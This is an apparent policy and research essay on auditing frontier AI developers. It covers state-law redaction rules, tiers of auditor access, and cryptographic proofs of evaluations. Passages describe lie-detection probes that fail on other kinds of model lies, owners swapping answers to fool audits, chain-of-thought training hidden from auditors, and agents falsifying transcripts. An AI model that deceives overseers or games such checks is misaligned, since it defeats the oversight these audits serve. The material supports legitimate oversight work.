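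A redaction must be "necessary", and the attorney general could argue that this depends on who will read the document. Hiding the tool's name may be necessary in a report that anyone can read, but not in one that only a few officials will read and that the law exempts from disclosure. On this more generous reading, the copy provided on request should have fewer redactions than the public one. That would give the second clause a purpose and explain why the exemption mentions unredacted reports.

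A developer would answer that the legislature wrote "with redactions" when it could have written "without". It might add that governments also get hacked, which is a real concern, but the same officials already receive confidential summaries of catastrophic risk under the Act. The wording favors the developer, though the attorney general has the better argument about the purpose. Illinois could resolve this by restoring New York's original phrase.

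### Challenging a redaction

In Illinois, the auditor is the first outsider able to spot an excessive redaction, because it checks compliance with the part of the Act that contains the redaction clause and can compare the published framework with the full text. If a developer has redacted text without a permitted reason and the deviation is material, the auditor should report it. The auditor cannot check the redactions to its own report, because the developer makes them after the report is written. The next year's auditor could, though by then the redactions might be a year old.

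Only the attorney general can seek a penalty for excessive redaction. The most suitable ground in all three laws is failure to publish a "compliant document". The attorney general would argue that a document with unnecessary redactions does not comply. If the developer also published a summary claiming that it followed its framework, the ban on materially misleading statements might apply, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

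A court could then decide whether the redaction was necessary, and the judge could read the redacted text in private. But getting to court would be difficult, because the attorney general would have to suspect a problem from a document that conceals it. Cen and colleagues describe the same catch-22 in lawsuits over AI. Unlike a platform that objects to a data request in the EU, a developer in these three states can redact first, and officials then have to find a reason to object.

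Members of the public have even fewer options. New York's and Illinois's laws rule out private lawsuits over violations, and in California only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Jake Hurfurt and Civio could at least take their requests for government documents to a tribunal or court. In Illinois, the public-records exemption would apply to a resident's request for the full audit report, even if the state had a copy. The resident could still complain to the attorney general, who doesn't have to act.

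The penalties are also small. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company large enough to face it. The current penalty clauses provide for fines but, unlike New York's original law, do not mention orders to comply, so a developer might pay the fine and keep the redacted passage hidden. Developers with revenue of $500 million or less must follow the redaction clause in their transparency reports, but they do not face the fines for defective documents.

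### Are audits premature?

Edinger (2026) reports in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that Illinois's bill passed with broad support. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, but three technology industry groups did not: NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress. They argued that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Without these, two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same developer.

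*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the argument weak. It replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing expertise. It also notes that the auditor checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the safeguards are good enough or how capable the model is. This makes the audit less subjective but also less informative, since a developer could pass while following a weak framework.

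The industry's objection is stronger when a framework is vague. NYU Stern gives the example of a company promising that it "may also solicit external expert input". An auditor cannot show that the company broke this promise, because the word "may" commits it to nothing. The law also fines developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. New York's requirement to describe procedures "in detail" may help, since a company is likely to publish one framework for all three states.

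A developer could also object that every auditor is another potential source of leaks, and METR's security lapses show that this can happen. Illinois's security protocols address this risk. They are reasonable for model weights or details of dangerous tests, which the auditor can examine on the developer's premises, but applying the strictest protocol to every document would slow the audit without making it much safer.

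California has since begun to address the lack of standards. In September 2026 its governor signed two bills on AI auditing, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system for independent organisations that assess AI, and the Transparency Coalition reports that state officials will convene working groups to write its standards. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting audits. California will still not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Illinois does require the audit but has no register, and its auditors could adopt California's standards once they are written.

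### New rules and federal pre-emption

New York could still recover some of what it lost, because the amended Act lets the office that enforces it write new reporting rules and specifically mentions sending frameworks to the office. The redaction clause applies to documents that a developer "publishes", so the office could argue that a framework sent in confidence should be complete. Illinois's Act grants no similar power, although NYU Stern suggests that the state agency could issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

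Congress could override the state laws. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July, he complained that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). A month earlier, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a bipartisan draft that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). If a three-year pre-emption began in January 2027 and covered Illinois's law, it would remove the audits due in 2028 and 2029.

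In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different draft. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to block models could do more for safety than an annual audit, but officials would need good evidence to use it, and audits are one way to get that evidence.

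The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes another proposal, in which a frontier developer suggested writing the three states' laws into federal law and then pre-empting the states. This would extend Illinois's audit requirement to the whole country, but if Congress copied the text unchanged, federal officials would also receive only the redacted report. The proposal would also strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation as an evaluator of frontier models. Congress could give the center the full audit reports and allow redactions only in the public version.

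## What each level of access lets an auditor find

The Illinois law entitles auditors to "all materials reasonably necessary", but it doesn't specify which materials they need to check each claim. Several groups of researchers have tried to work this out by defining access tiers, which set what an auditor may see, and on what conditions, according to the purpose of the audit. Good tiers would let an owner with a real secret grant limited access instead of refusing, and show readers how far to trust the result.

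### Four ways to divide access

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence readers need. At Level 1, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and trust most of what the company tells them. At Level 2, they spend longer, rerun some of the company's own tests, and check whether staff follow its written policies. A Level 3 audit lasts for years, and auditors can investigate anything that concerns them. A Level 4 audit should catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditors, and could one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

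*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with what the company provides. Its three Access Levels combine access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper places grey-box access, which exposes some of the model's internals, between black-box and white-box access. Evaluators with grey-box access might see the probability the model gave to each word it wrote, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data.

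In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) divide access by the auditor's role. Most internal auditors would read policies and governance records. Only technical evaluators would see the weights, and they would work in a secure environment called a clean room. An internal audit team reports to the company's board, so it isn't independent in the sense used here, but a company can hire outsiders to do the work.

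In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined what could go wrong with each kind of access. They ran a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and consulted 39 experts, some from AI companies. Google supported the project. The taskforce borrowed the three Access Levels, sorted access into seven types, and rated the security risks of each type as low, medium or high.

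| Proposal and tier | What the auditor can examine | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, Assurance Level 1 | Outputs and chain of thought from several versions of one system, and limited internal information | One evaluation organisation or a small team | Conflict-of-interest disclosures |
| Assurance Level 2 | Some internals, samples of training logs, records of computing power, safety documents and staff | Accredited evaluators and specialist subcontractors | Cooling-off periods, limits on dependence on one client, disclosed terms |
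| Assurance Level 3 | Internals of every model, training data, and any process or decision | Several accredited auditors, for years | Payment from someone other than the company, and a body that oversees the auditors |
| Assurance Level 4 | All of the above, plus hardware and short-notice inspections of sites | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Possible security clearances, tamper-evident logs |
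| Charnock and colleagues, Access Level 1 | Outputs, chain of thought, versions without safety training, system prompt, and details of safeguards | Outside evaluators | Remote access that keeps the weights on the developer's servers |
| Access Level 2 | All of the above, plus word probabilities, fine-tuning and the methods behind internal tests | Outside evaluators | Remote access, non-disclosure agreements, separation of duties |
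| Access Level 3 | All of the above, plus the model's internal calculations, details of training data and full internal test reports | Outside evaluators | Monitored environments, expiring accounts, records of every action |
| Gomez and colleagues, general tier | Governance documents, policies, staff and finance records | Generalist auditors | Read-only access on ordinary company systems |
| Technical tier | Weights, logs of attacks on the model, evidence from security incidents | Technical evaluators | Clean room with no outside network and no way to export data |
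| Hurel and colleagues, Access Levels 1 to 3 | Seven types of access, from queries to hardware | Evaluation companies and independent researchers | Vetting, expiring accounts, session logs, isolated fine-tuning |

The same label can cover different access in different proposals. Charnock and colleagues include the raw chain of thought and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) in Access Level 1. RUSI puts both in Access Level 2, although it took the labels from them. RUSI's Access Level 3 includes the weights, whereas Charnock and colleagues list only the calculations the weights produce. An auditor who signs a contract for "Access Level 1" could therefore find that the company never meant to show the model's reasoning.

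Real audits don't match the levels exactly either. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had transcripts and interviews like those of Assurance Level 2, but far less time and no access to the main model.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered Level 1 achievable and expected Level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought Level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027 if investment began soon. They roughly estimated that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a Level 2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the cost of hiring auditors is a weak reason to stay at Level 1. The demands on staff time and the risk to the company's secrets are better reasons.

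### What European law requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, access to internal components and to versions of the model without safeguards.

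The code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it precisely. It refers to three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to their Access Levels 1, 2 and 3. "Best practice" is the lowest of the three because it means what developers already commonly do.

Charnock and colleagues also work out a minimum from the code's more specific rules. The code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, it requires developers to give outsiders the chain of thought and the least restricted versions of a model. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the security risks are similar. This is sensible, but a developer could answer that the code requires this access only for monitoring.

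In 2025, outside evaluators got much less than 20 days. Anthropic gave them a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that in one to three weeks evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But a longer period can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results apply to a version nobody will use.

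Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission enforces the Act, not the code, so if a developer gave evaluators three days, the legal question would be whether it had tested its model adequately. The evaluators have no right to demand more time, whereas vetted researchers can request platform data under the Digital Services Act.

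The AI Act also requires the Commission and the experts it appoints to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information, which makes it hard for a developer to refuse the Commission on the ground of secrecy. But when a developer hires an evaluator, their contract largely determines what the evaluator must keep secret and what it may publish. The terms METR negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI therefore still matter in Europe.

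### What auditors lose at the lower tiers

Casper and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on black-box access in 2024. Their paper is a survey and an argument rather than an experiment. They point out that an auditor with a finite number of queries can prove that a model has a fault by triggering it, but can't prove that the fault is absent. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter.

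One example is a chatbot that flatters its users' political views. With black-box access, an auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers. Even if the answers match, the chatbot may still flatter users on questions the auditor didn't ask. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal calculations reveal the user's politics. If the user's politics can't be detected there by any method, the model is much less likely to treat conservatives and liberals differently.

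Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the value of access in simulated audits. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the model each probe could see, how many queries it had and how large the probe was, and ran every combination 64 times.

In their fairness audit, the researchers built 1,650 small models and used probes to estimate the gap between each model's average predictions for two groups. They also measured the true gap, which can range from 0 to 1. For all but the smallest probes, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough outputs needs little else.

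Access to the model's internals mattered much more when the owner cheated. In this simulation, the auditor asks about one person and the owner returns the model's answer for a similar person who got the opposite result. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised this by 0.08 on average. The layer of calculations nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because the input layer retains traces of the person the model actually assessed.

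These gains bring the average to only about 0.7, so cheating isn't easy to spot even with access to internals. But an auditor who sees only predictions can't spot this kind of cheating. In the fairness audit, the probes received honest answers. An auditor who checks a lender for discrimination using only outputs is assuming that the lender hasn't swapped any of them.

The third simulation tested whether probes could tell when a language model was lying. It used four openly available models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Probes with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internals scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 for probes with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average, so fairly limited access provided most of the benefit.

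These probes were trained on models that researchers had instructed to lie. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew something dangerous, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and all the data. For one kind of lie, the probes did worse when given more of the model's internals. Casper and colleagues are right that white-box access allows better methods, but an auditor can still misuse them. A company could give an auditor full access and still receive a clean report because the detector was trained on different kinds of lies from those its model tells.

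The study covers three tasks, and two of them used models far smaller than any commercial chatbot. Better probes might also change the results. Still, owners and auditors could use the results when they negotiate access. If an owner won't reveal internals for a fairness audit, the auditor could ask for more queries instead. That would be a bad trade for an auditor who suspects manipulation.

Privacy measures can also hide problems. In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits that checked whether an algorithm disadvantaged a particular group, such as non-white defendants seeking parole. They compared several ways of protecting the privacy of the people in the data.

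Under differential privacy, auditors receive only totals for each group, with a little random noise added so that nobody can work out whether a given person is included. Auditors could still measure fairness accurately from these totals, though the noise matters more for small groups. An error of five people changes the rate by 0.5 percentage points for a group of 1,000, but by 25 points for a group of 20. Auditors also can't explain a disparity from totals alone. They might learn that an algorithm rejects older applicants more often, but they couldn't check whether income or health accounts for it.

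Another way is to share individual records but leave out some information. Zaccour and colleagues found that auditors with incomplete data were more likely to underestimate disparities. A disparity that shows up in such data therefore deserves to be taken seriously, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that an owner generates to imitate the real ones, did worse. In the simulations, these records tended to smooth away the disparities that auditors were looking for. An owner that offered synthetic data out of sincere concern for privacy could therefore still look fairer than it is. Zaccour and colleagues recommend public totals as a minimum, and also letting auditors analyse the complete records in a secure environment.

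Auditors who lack documents and interviews miss cases where safeguards fail in practice. Gomez and colleagues explain that written procedures show only how a safeguard should work, and that auditors need incident records and conversations with staff to learn whether it works that way. They cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where the company had documented its procedures but audits of daily operations found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

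### Testing three claims

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses requests for help making nerve agents, that nobody trained the model's chain of thought to look harmless, and that nobody can copy the model's weights out of the company's systems.

An auditor can test the claim about refusals with black-box access, and one harmful answer disproves it. If the auditor sends 3,000 varied requests and the model refuses them all, the auditor can conclude from a standard statistical rule, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1 percent. That still allows up to about 1,000 harmful answers per million requests. The figure also applies only to requests like those in the sample, and an attacker will look for different ones.

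Access Level 1 improves this test by letting the auditor switch off the filters around the model. If the model then answers freely, the filters were the only safeguard, and anyone who gets past them will get the answer. The auditor needs fine-tuning access, which begins at Access Level 2, to test whether the model would still refuse after an attacker retrained it. At either level, the auditor may be testing a different version from the one the public uses, because developers keep many versions, including some for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check for this from Assurance Level 2.

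The main danger in this audit is that the auditor's notes may list requests that bypass the model's safeguards. RUSI rates the risk of such bypasses as high even with simple query access. The auditor should store successful attacks securely, report them to the developer first, and publish only their success rate until the developer has fixed the problem. The developer should also limit how many queries the auditor's account can send and set the account to expire.

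The claim about training is harder to check because it concerns the past. Two developers could train models in different ways and end up with models that behave similarly. Even white-box access to the finished model isn't enough, since Casper and colleagues list evaluating a developer's methods among the tasks that require outside-the-box access. Access Level 3 also falls short. It includes details of the training data, but Charnock and colleagues designed it for testing dangerous capabilities and don't list training logs or records of computing power as part of it.

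The lowest suitable tier is Assurance Level 2, where auditors read samples of the logs and interview staff. At this level they could catch an honest mistake like Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure on the chain of thought. To find a training run that the developer left out of the logs, auditors need Level 3, where they compare the developer's records with the total computing power it used.

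This comparison works better for large runs than for small ones. If a developer's chips ran for 100 million hours in a year and its records explain 99 percent of them, one million hours are unexplained. A training run that needed 20 million hours couldn't fit in that gap, but a thousand runs of 1,000 hours each could, and a developer might need only one short run to change how a model presents its reasoning. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect relatively small hidden runs only at Level 4, which nobody can yet provide. For now, an auditor could report finding no such training in the available records, but couldn't rule it out.

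Training records are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and RUSI sees a high risk that access to training data would help a rival rebuild the model's capabilities. The auditor could read the records at the developer's offices and take away only agreed notes. Auditors who read them should not work on a competitor's training methods for some time afterwards, although their colleagues could. The published conclusion need not describe the training method in detail.

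No amount of access to the model will test the claim about the weights, because that claim isn't about the model's behaviour. Gomez and colleagues place the security of the weights in audits of the surrounding systems. An auditor needs to know who can reach the weights, how the company logs access, what happened in past incidents, and whether staff use shortcuts. Access Level 3 includes the company's rules on employee access, but reading a rule doesn't show whether anyone enforces it. Assurance Level 2 is again the lowest suitable tier, because auditors at that level can find basic security failures. A developer that expects attacks by foreign governments would need a deeper audit.

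An auditor testing whether someone can steal a model's weights should not receive a copy, because that copy could also be stolen. The developer could instead store a dummy file of the same size under the same protections, and the auditor's security specialists could try to extract it. Their findings would help thieves, so the developer should fix the weaknesses before anyone publishes them.

No audit can establish that copying the weights is impossible. Brundage and colleagues concede that even Level 4 could miss a completely new technique. The auditor could report that specialists with a given level of access tried to copy the weights for six weeks and failed. This is a weaker claim than the developer's, but an auditor can verify it.

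### When the owner chooses the tier

In these examples the auditor chose the tier to fit the claim, but in practice the system's owner usually decides and may offer the lowest tier as if it were sufficient. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs, a claim they call unsubstantiated. New York's DNA software is a counterexample, because only someone who read the code found its hidden step.

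The EU code's use of the term "best practice" could make this worse. If it means what most developers do, developers could meet the standard even if they all offered little access. Charnock and colleagues based their lowest access level partly on what companies already provide, so it has the same weakness. They reply that meeting the best-practice standard doesn't guarantee compliance with the code, and that their levels should rise as practice improves. They also think frontier companies could clearly provide Access Level 2 today.

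Brundage and colleagues would require each audit report to state its level, so that nobody mistakes a three-week test for a thorough investigation. They also list what auditors cannot detect at each level, which at Level 1 includes any deliberate concealment. Publishing that list beside the conclusion would probably prevent the mistake better than the level number would, because few readers will remember what "Level 1" means.

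They also want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. They cite accounting standards, under which an auditor who can't get enough evidence withholds a clean opinion. Withholding a clean opinion is milder than assuming the worst, and probably fairer to a company with a real secret. An AI auditor could do the same by stating which claim it couldn't check, what it asked to see, and what reason the company gave for refusing.

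### A small circle of cleared auditors

Few organisations have the skills and security to examine a frontier model's internals. If companies give deep access only to these few, the auditors may come to depend on the companies. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a small group of embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a larger group of outsiders with more independence but less access.

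Brundage and colleagues respond with rules that become stricter at higher levels. From Level 2, auditors would have to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs and could not rely too heavily on one client. From Level 3, someone other than the company would pay them, and an oversight body would read their unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. At Level 4, separate teams would check the same company.

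These rules address auditors' dependence on companies for money better than their dependence on companies for access. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation and still worried about being invited back. The payment rule also begins at a level that doesn't exist yet, so a Level 2 auditor could spend many months inside a company that pays its fees. Companies and auditors could adopt the stricter rule earlier, for example by having companies pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors.

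Outsiders with less access can help check the work of cleared auditors. The fairness results suggest that many independent groups, each with plenty of queries but no access to a model's internals, could test it for discrimination about as well as an insider, provided that the owner gives honest answers. If they found a disparity that a cleared auditor had missed, the public would have a reason to question that auditor's other conclusions. Companies that open their internals to a few auditors should therefore not restrict ordinary research access in exchange.

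### More access, more ways to steal

RUSI's taskforce says every type of access carries some risk. Even an auditor who sees only outputs can use them to train an imitation of the model. The taskforce considers "write access", the ability to change the model, the most dangerous because someone could remove the model's safeguards or insert a hidden flaw. Hurel and colleagues also note that after Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

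RUSI based its ratings on expert judgement, published research and known incidents, and calls them indicative. They don't measure how often auditors leak. The LLaMA case is an argument against sending weights to outsiders rather than against letting outsiders study them. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors send their tests to the developer's servers, which run them on the real model and return only the results. Auditors could first develop the tests on a mock version that contains no secrets.

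This arrangement gives auditors most of the benefits of white-box access, but some results reveal more than they seem to, and an auditor who collects enough of them could reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest a process for developers to challenge particular requests. Someone other than the developer would have to decide those challenges, or developers could use the process as another way to refuse access.

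Charnock and colleagues think Access Level 2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks, although it includes fine-tuning, which RUSI counts as write access. The two views are easier to reconcile if the auditor fine-tunes an isolated copy that the developer deletes afterwards, because the auditor then can't alter the model the public uses. A thief could still want the copy, especially if the auditor has removed its safeguards, so the copy should never leave the developer's servers.

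For the most sensitive material, auditors can work on site. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called this the preferred format but considered it unfeasible at the time. METR's visits to OpenAI the following year showed that it can work, at least for a few people over a few days. On-site inspection has a larger precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

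Casper and colleagues add that employees may pass on more secrets than auditors do, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. A company that trusts hundreds of staff with its training methods can reasonably ask an auditor to follow the same security rules, and stricter rules for access to the weights. But it would need a specific reason to conclude that no auditor could follow them.

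## Technical proofs that an audit was done on the right system

Security rules reduce the risk of giving an auditor access, but each side may still have something it won't share with the other. A developer may refuse to let outsiders handle its model's weights, and an auditor may refuse to hand over its test questions. If the developer then runs the test alone and reports a score, the auditor has to trust the developer's report.

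*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) explains why the auditor's secrets need protection as well as the owner's. A government may have test questions about weapons that it can't show a company, and a commercial auditor's questions may be its intellectual property. A company that has seen the questions can also train its model to answer them. An evaluation that protects only the owner's secrets therefore rules out some of the most useful tests.

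Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 12 percent on a secret test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. The auditor may want proof of four things:

- which model ran
- which test ran
- that the reported score is what this model got on this test
- that nobody has altered the records since

Proving one of these does not prove the others. A developer could report an accurate score for a weaker model, or run the right model on only the easy questions.

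### Commitments and hash-chained logs

A cryptographic commitment ties a developer to a specific file without revealing the file. The developer puts the model's weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. With a standard function such as SHA-256, the same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The developer publishes the hash before the test. If the developer later has to show someone the weights, that person can hash them and check that the result matches the published hash.

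The auditor can commit to the test in the same way, which stops it from swapping in harder questions after seeing the model's answers. But a hash hides a file only if nobody can guess what the file contains. If the secret is "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. To prevent this, whoever commits to a short secret adds a long random number before hashing it and reveals the number later.

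A hash-chained log applies this idea to records that grow over time. Each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

new hash = H(previous hash, new entry)

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The log starts with a hash of 100 and records four test scores.

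| Entry | Score | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 100 × 37 + 91 = 3,791 | 791 |
| 2 | 64 | 791 × 37 + 64 = 29,331 | 331 |
| 3 | 88 | 331 × 37 + 88 = 12,335 | 335 |
| 4 | 93 | 335 × 37 + 93 = 12,488 | 488 |

The auditor writes down the last hash, 488. Later the owner deletes the embarrassing 64 and recalculates the hashes after it. The 88 now follows the hash 791, which gives 29,355 and a hash of 355. The 93 then gives 13,228 and a hash of 228. The auditor compares 228 with 488 and knows that the log has changed.

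The owner could still cheat with this toy function, because changing the last score from 93 to 353 would bring the hash back to 488. Nobody knows how to find such a replacement when the hash function is SHA-256.

The check works only if the auditor gets the last hash before the owner changes anything. If the owner keeps all the hashes to itself, it can delete the 64 and present 228 as the original. Auditors should therefore collect the latest hash regularly, or have the owner publish it.

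The auditor also can't use the log to detect an entry that was false from the start, like those in the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified. If the second score was really 44 and the owner typed 64, every hash would be the same as in the table. The auditor can't use the chain to detect a test that the owner ran but never logged, either. To prove that an entry is true, the auditor needs evidence about the computation that produced it.

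### Running the test inside a sealed processor

One source of such evidence is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs code in isolation and can certify which code it ran. It encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. When the environment starts, the chip hashes the software it loaded and signs the hashes with that key. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the hashes with those of published code. This process is called remote attestation.

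Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around it:

1. The environment starts up from open-source software, creates fresh encryption keys, and attests to both.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions, so that only this environment can open them.
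3. The environment hashes everything it has received, runs the test, and produces one overall score.
4. It signs a statement that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score. The statement goes into a public log.
5. Later, a member of the public can use the model in another such environment. Each answer comes with a signed statement that it came from the model with that score.

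If the hardware works, the signed statement proves the first three things on the auditor's list, and the public log helps with the fourth. Neither side sees the other's secret. Goyal and colleagues simulated an owner who cheats by returning the model's answer for a different person. The design would also prevent this, because the owner can't choose which answer goes back.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's version of the technology and tested Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, on multiple-choice knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. The environment had too little memory for the full model, so they compressed it by storing each weight in 4 bits. They compared this setup with the same compressed model on an ordinary processor, and with the 16-bit model on a graphics processor (GPU),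 the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

| | Trusted execution environment | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, processing 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours in the environment and about eight minutes on the GPU. The protected version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that gap comes from using an ordinary processor, which cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU even without the protection. Adding the protection roughly doubled the cost. The paper's introduction cites the 21.7 figure, which leaves out the protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times, although in 2025 the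 technology could not yet spread one model over several GPUs, which the largest models need.

The drop in accuracy is a separate problem. Compression probably explains most of it, because accuracy was about as low on the ordinary processor. The design lets the environment certify that it made the compressed model from the original, so nobody can substitute an unrelated one, but this doesn't prove that the two models behave alike. A model that loses seven points through compression could look safer on a test of dangerous knowledge than the one people use.

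### Proving a score without showing the model

The second approach, a zero-knowledge proof, needs no special hardware. It shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the weights with a particular hash produce a particular output from a particular input.

In a simplified version, the developer translates the model's calculation into a very long list of equations. It commits to its weights and every intermediate number, then combines the equations into a claim that two polynomials are equal. (A polynomial is an expression such as 3x² + 5x + 1.) A random process picks a value of x, and the developer proves that the two polynomials match there. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can match at no more than 1,000 values of x. If x comes from two billion possible values, a false claim has at most a one in two million chance of passing, and a larger range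 makes the chance negligible. The developer must commit before x is picked because otherwise it could choose numbers that make the polynomials match at that value. It also mixes in random numbers so that no one can learn anything about the weights from the values it reveals.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to whole tests. The developer proves each of the model's answers separately and publishes the proofs together, and anyone can confirm that all the proofs involve the same hidden weights. If the developer doesn't want to release the individual answers, it can add a proof that those answers produce the stated score. South and colleagues note that publishing only an overall accuracy score for face recognition could hide much better performance on white and male faces, which an outsider could discover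 from the individual answers.

Their system was practical only for tiny models. Proving one prediction took 0.3 seconds for a simple neural network with 3,600 parameters. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, proving a single token took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and required a 219-gigabyte file. At that rate, proving 500 one-token answers one after another would take about 16 days. Checking the single-token proof took less than three seconds.

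Newer systems are much faster. *ZKTorch* (2025) cut the proving time for the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 from 3,601 seconds under an earlier system to 599. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU.

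The largest model that a proof system has handled so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced that system, FlashProve. According to Solberg, who built a competing system, FlashProve processes 24 passages of 1,024 tokens at a time, at about 111 tokens per second on one GPU.

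| System | Parameters | What it proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | One token | 2,781 seconds |
| *ZKTorch* | 117 million | One run of GPT-2 | 599 seconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | 24 passages of 1,024 tokens | About 220 seconds |

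The systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so these times are only a rough guide, but the progress is large. If each question fits in one passage and has a one-token answer, FlashProve could prove 500 answers in about 77 minutes. South and colleagues' system would have taken 16 days for a model less than a millionth of the size.

Generating a proof still costs far more than running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times. A company could not easily pay that for every customer's message, but it could for a test of a few thousand questions. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request with Sable at 6.4 cents.

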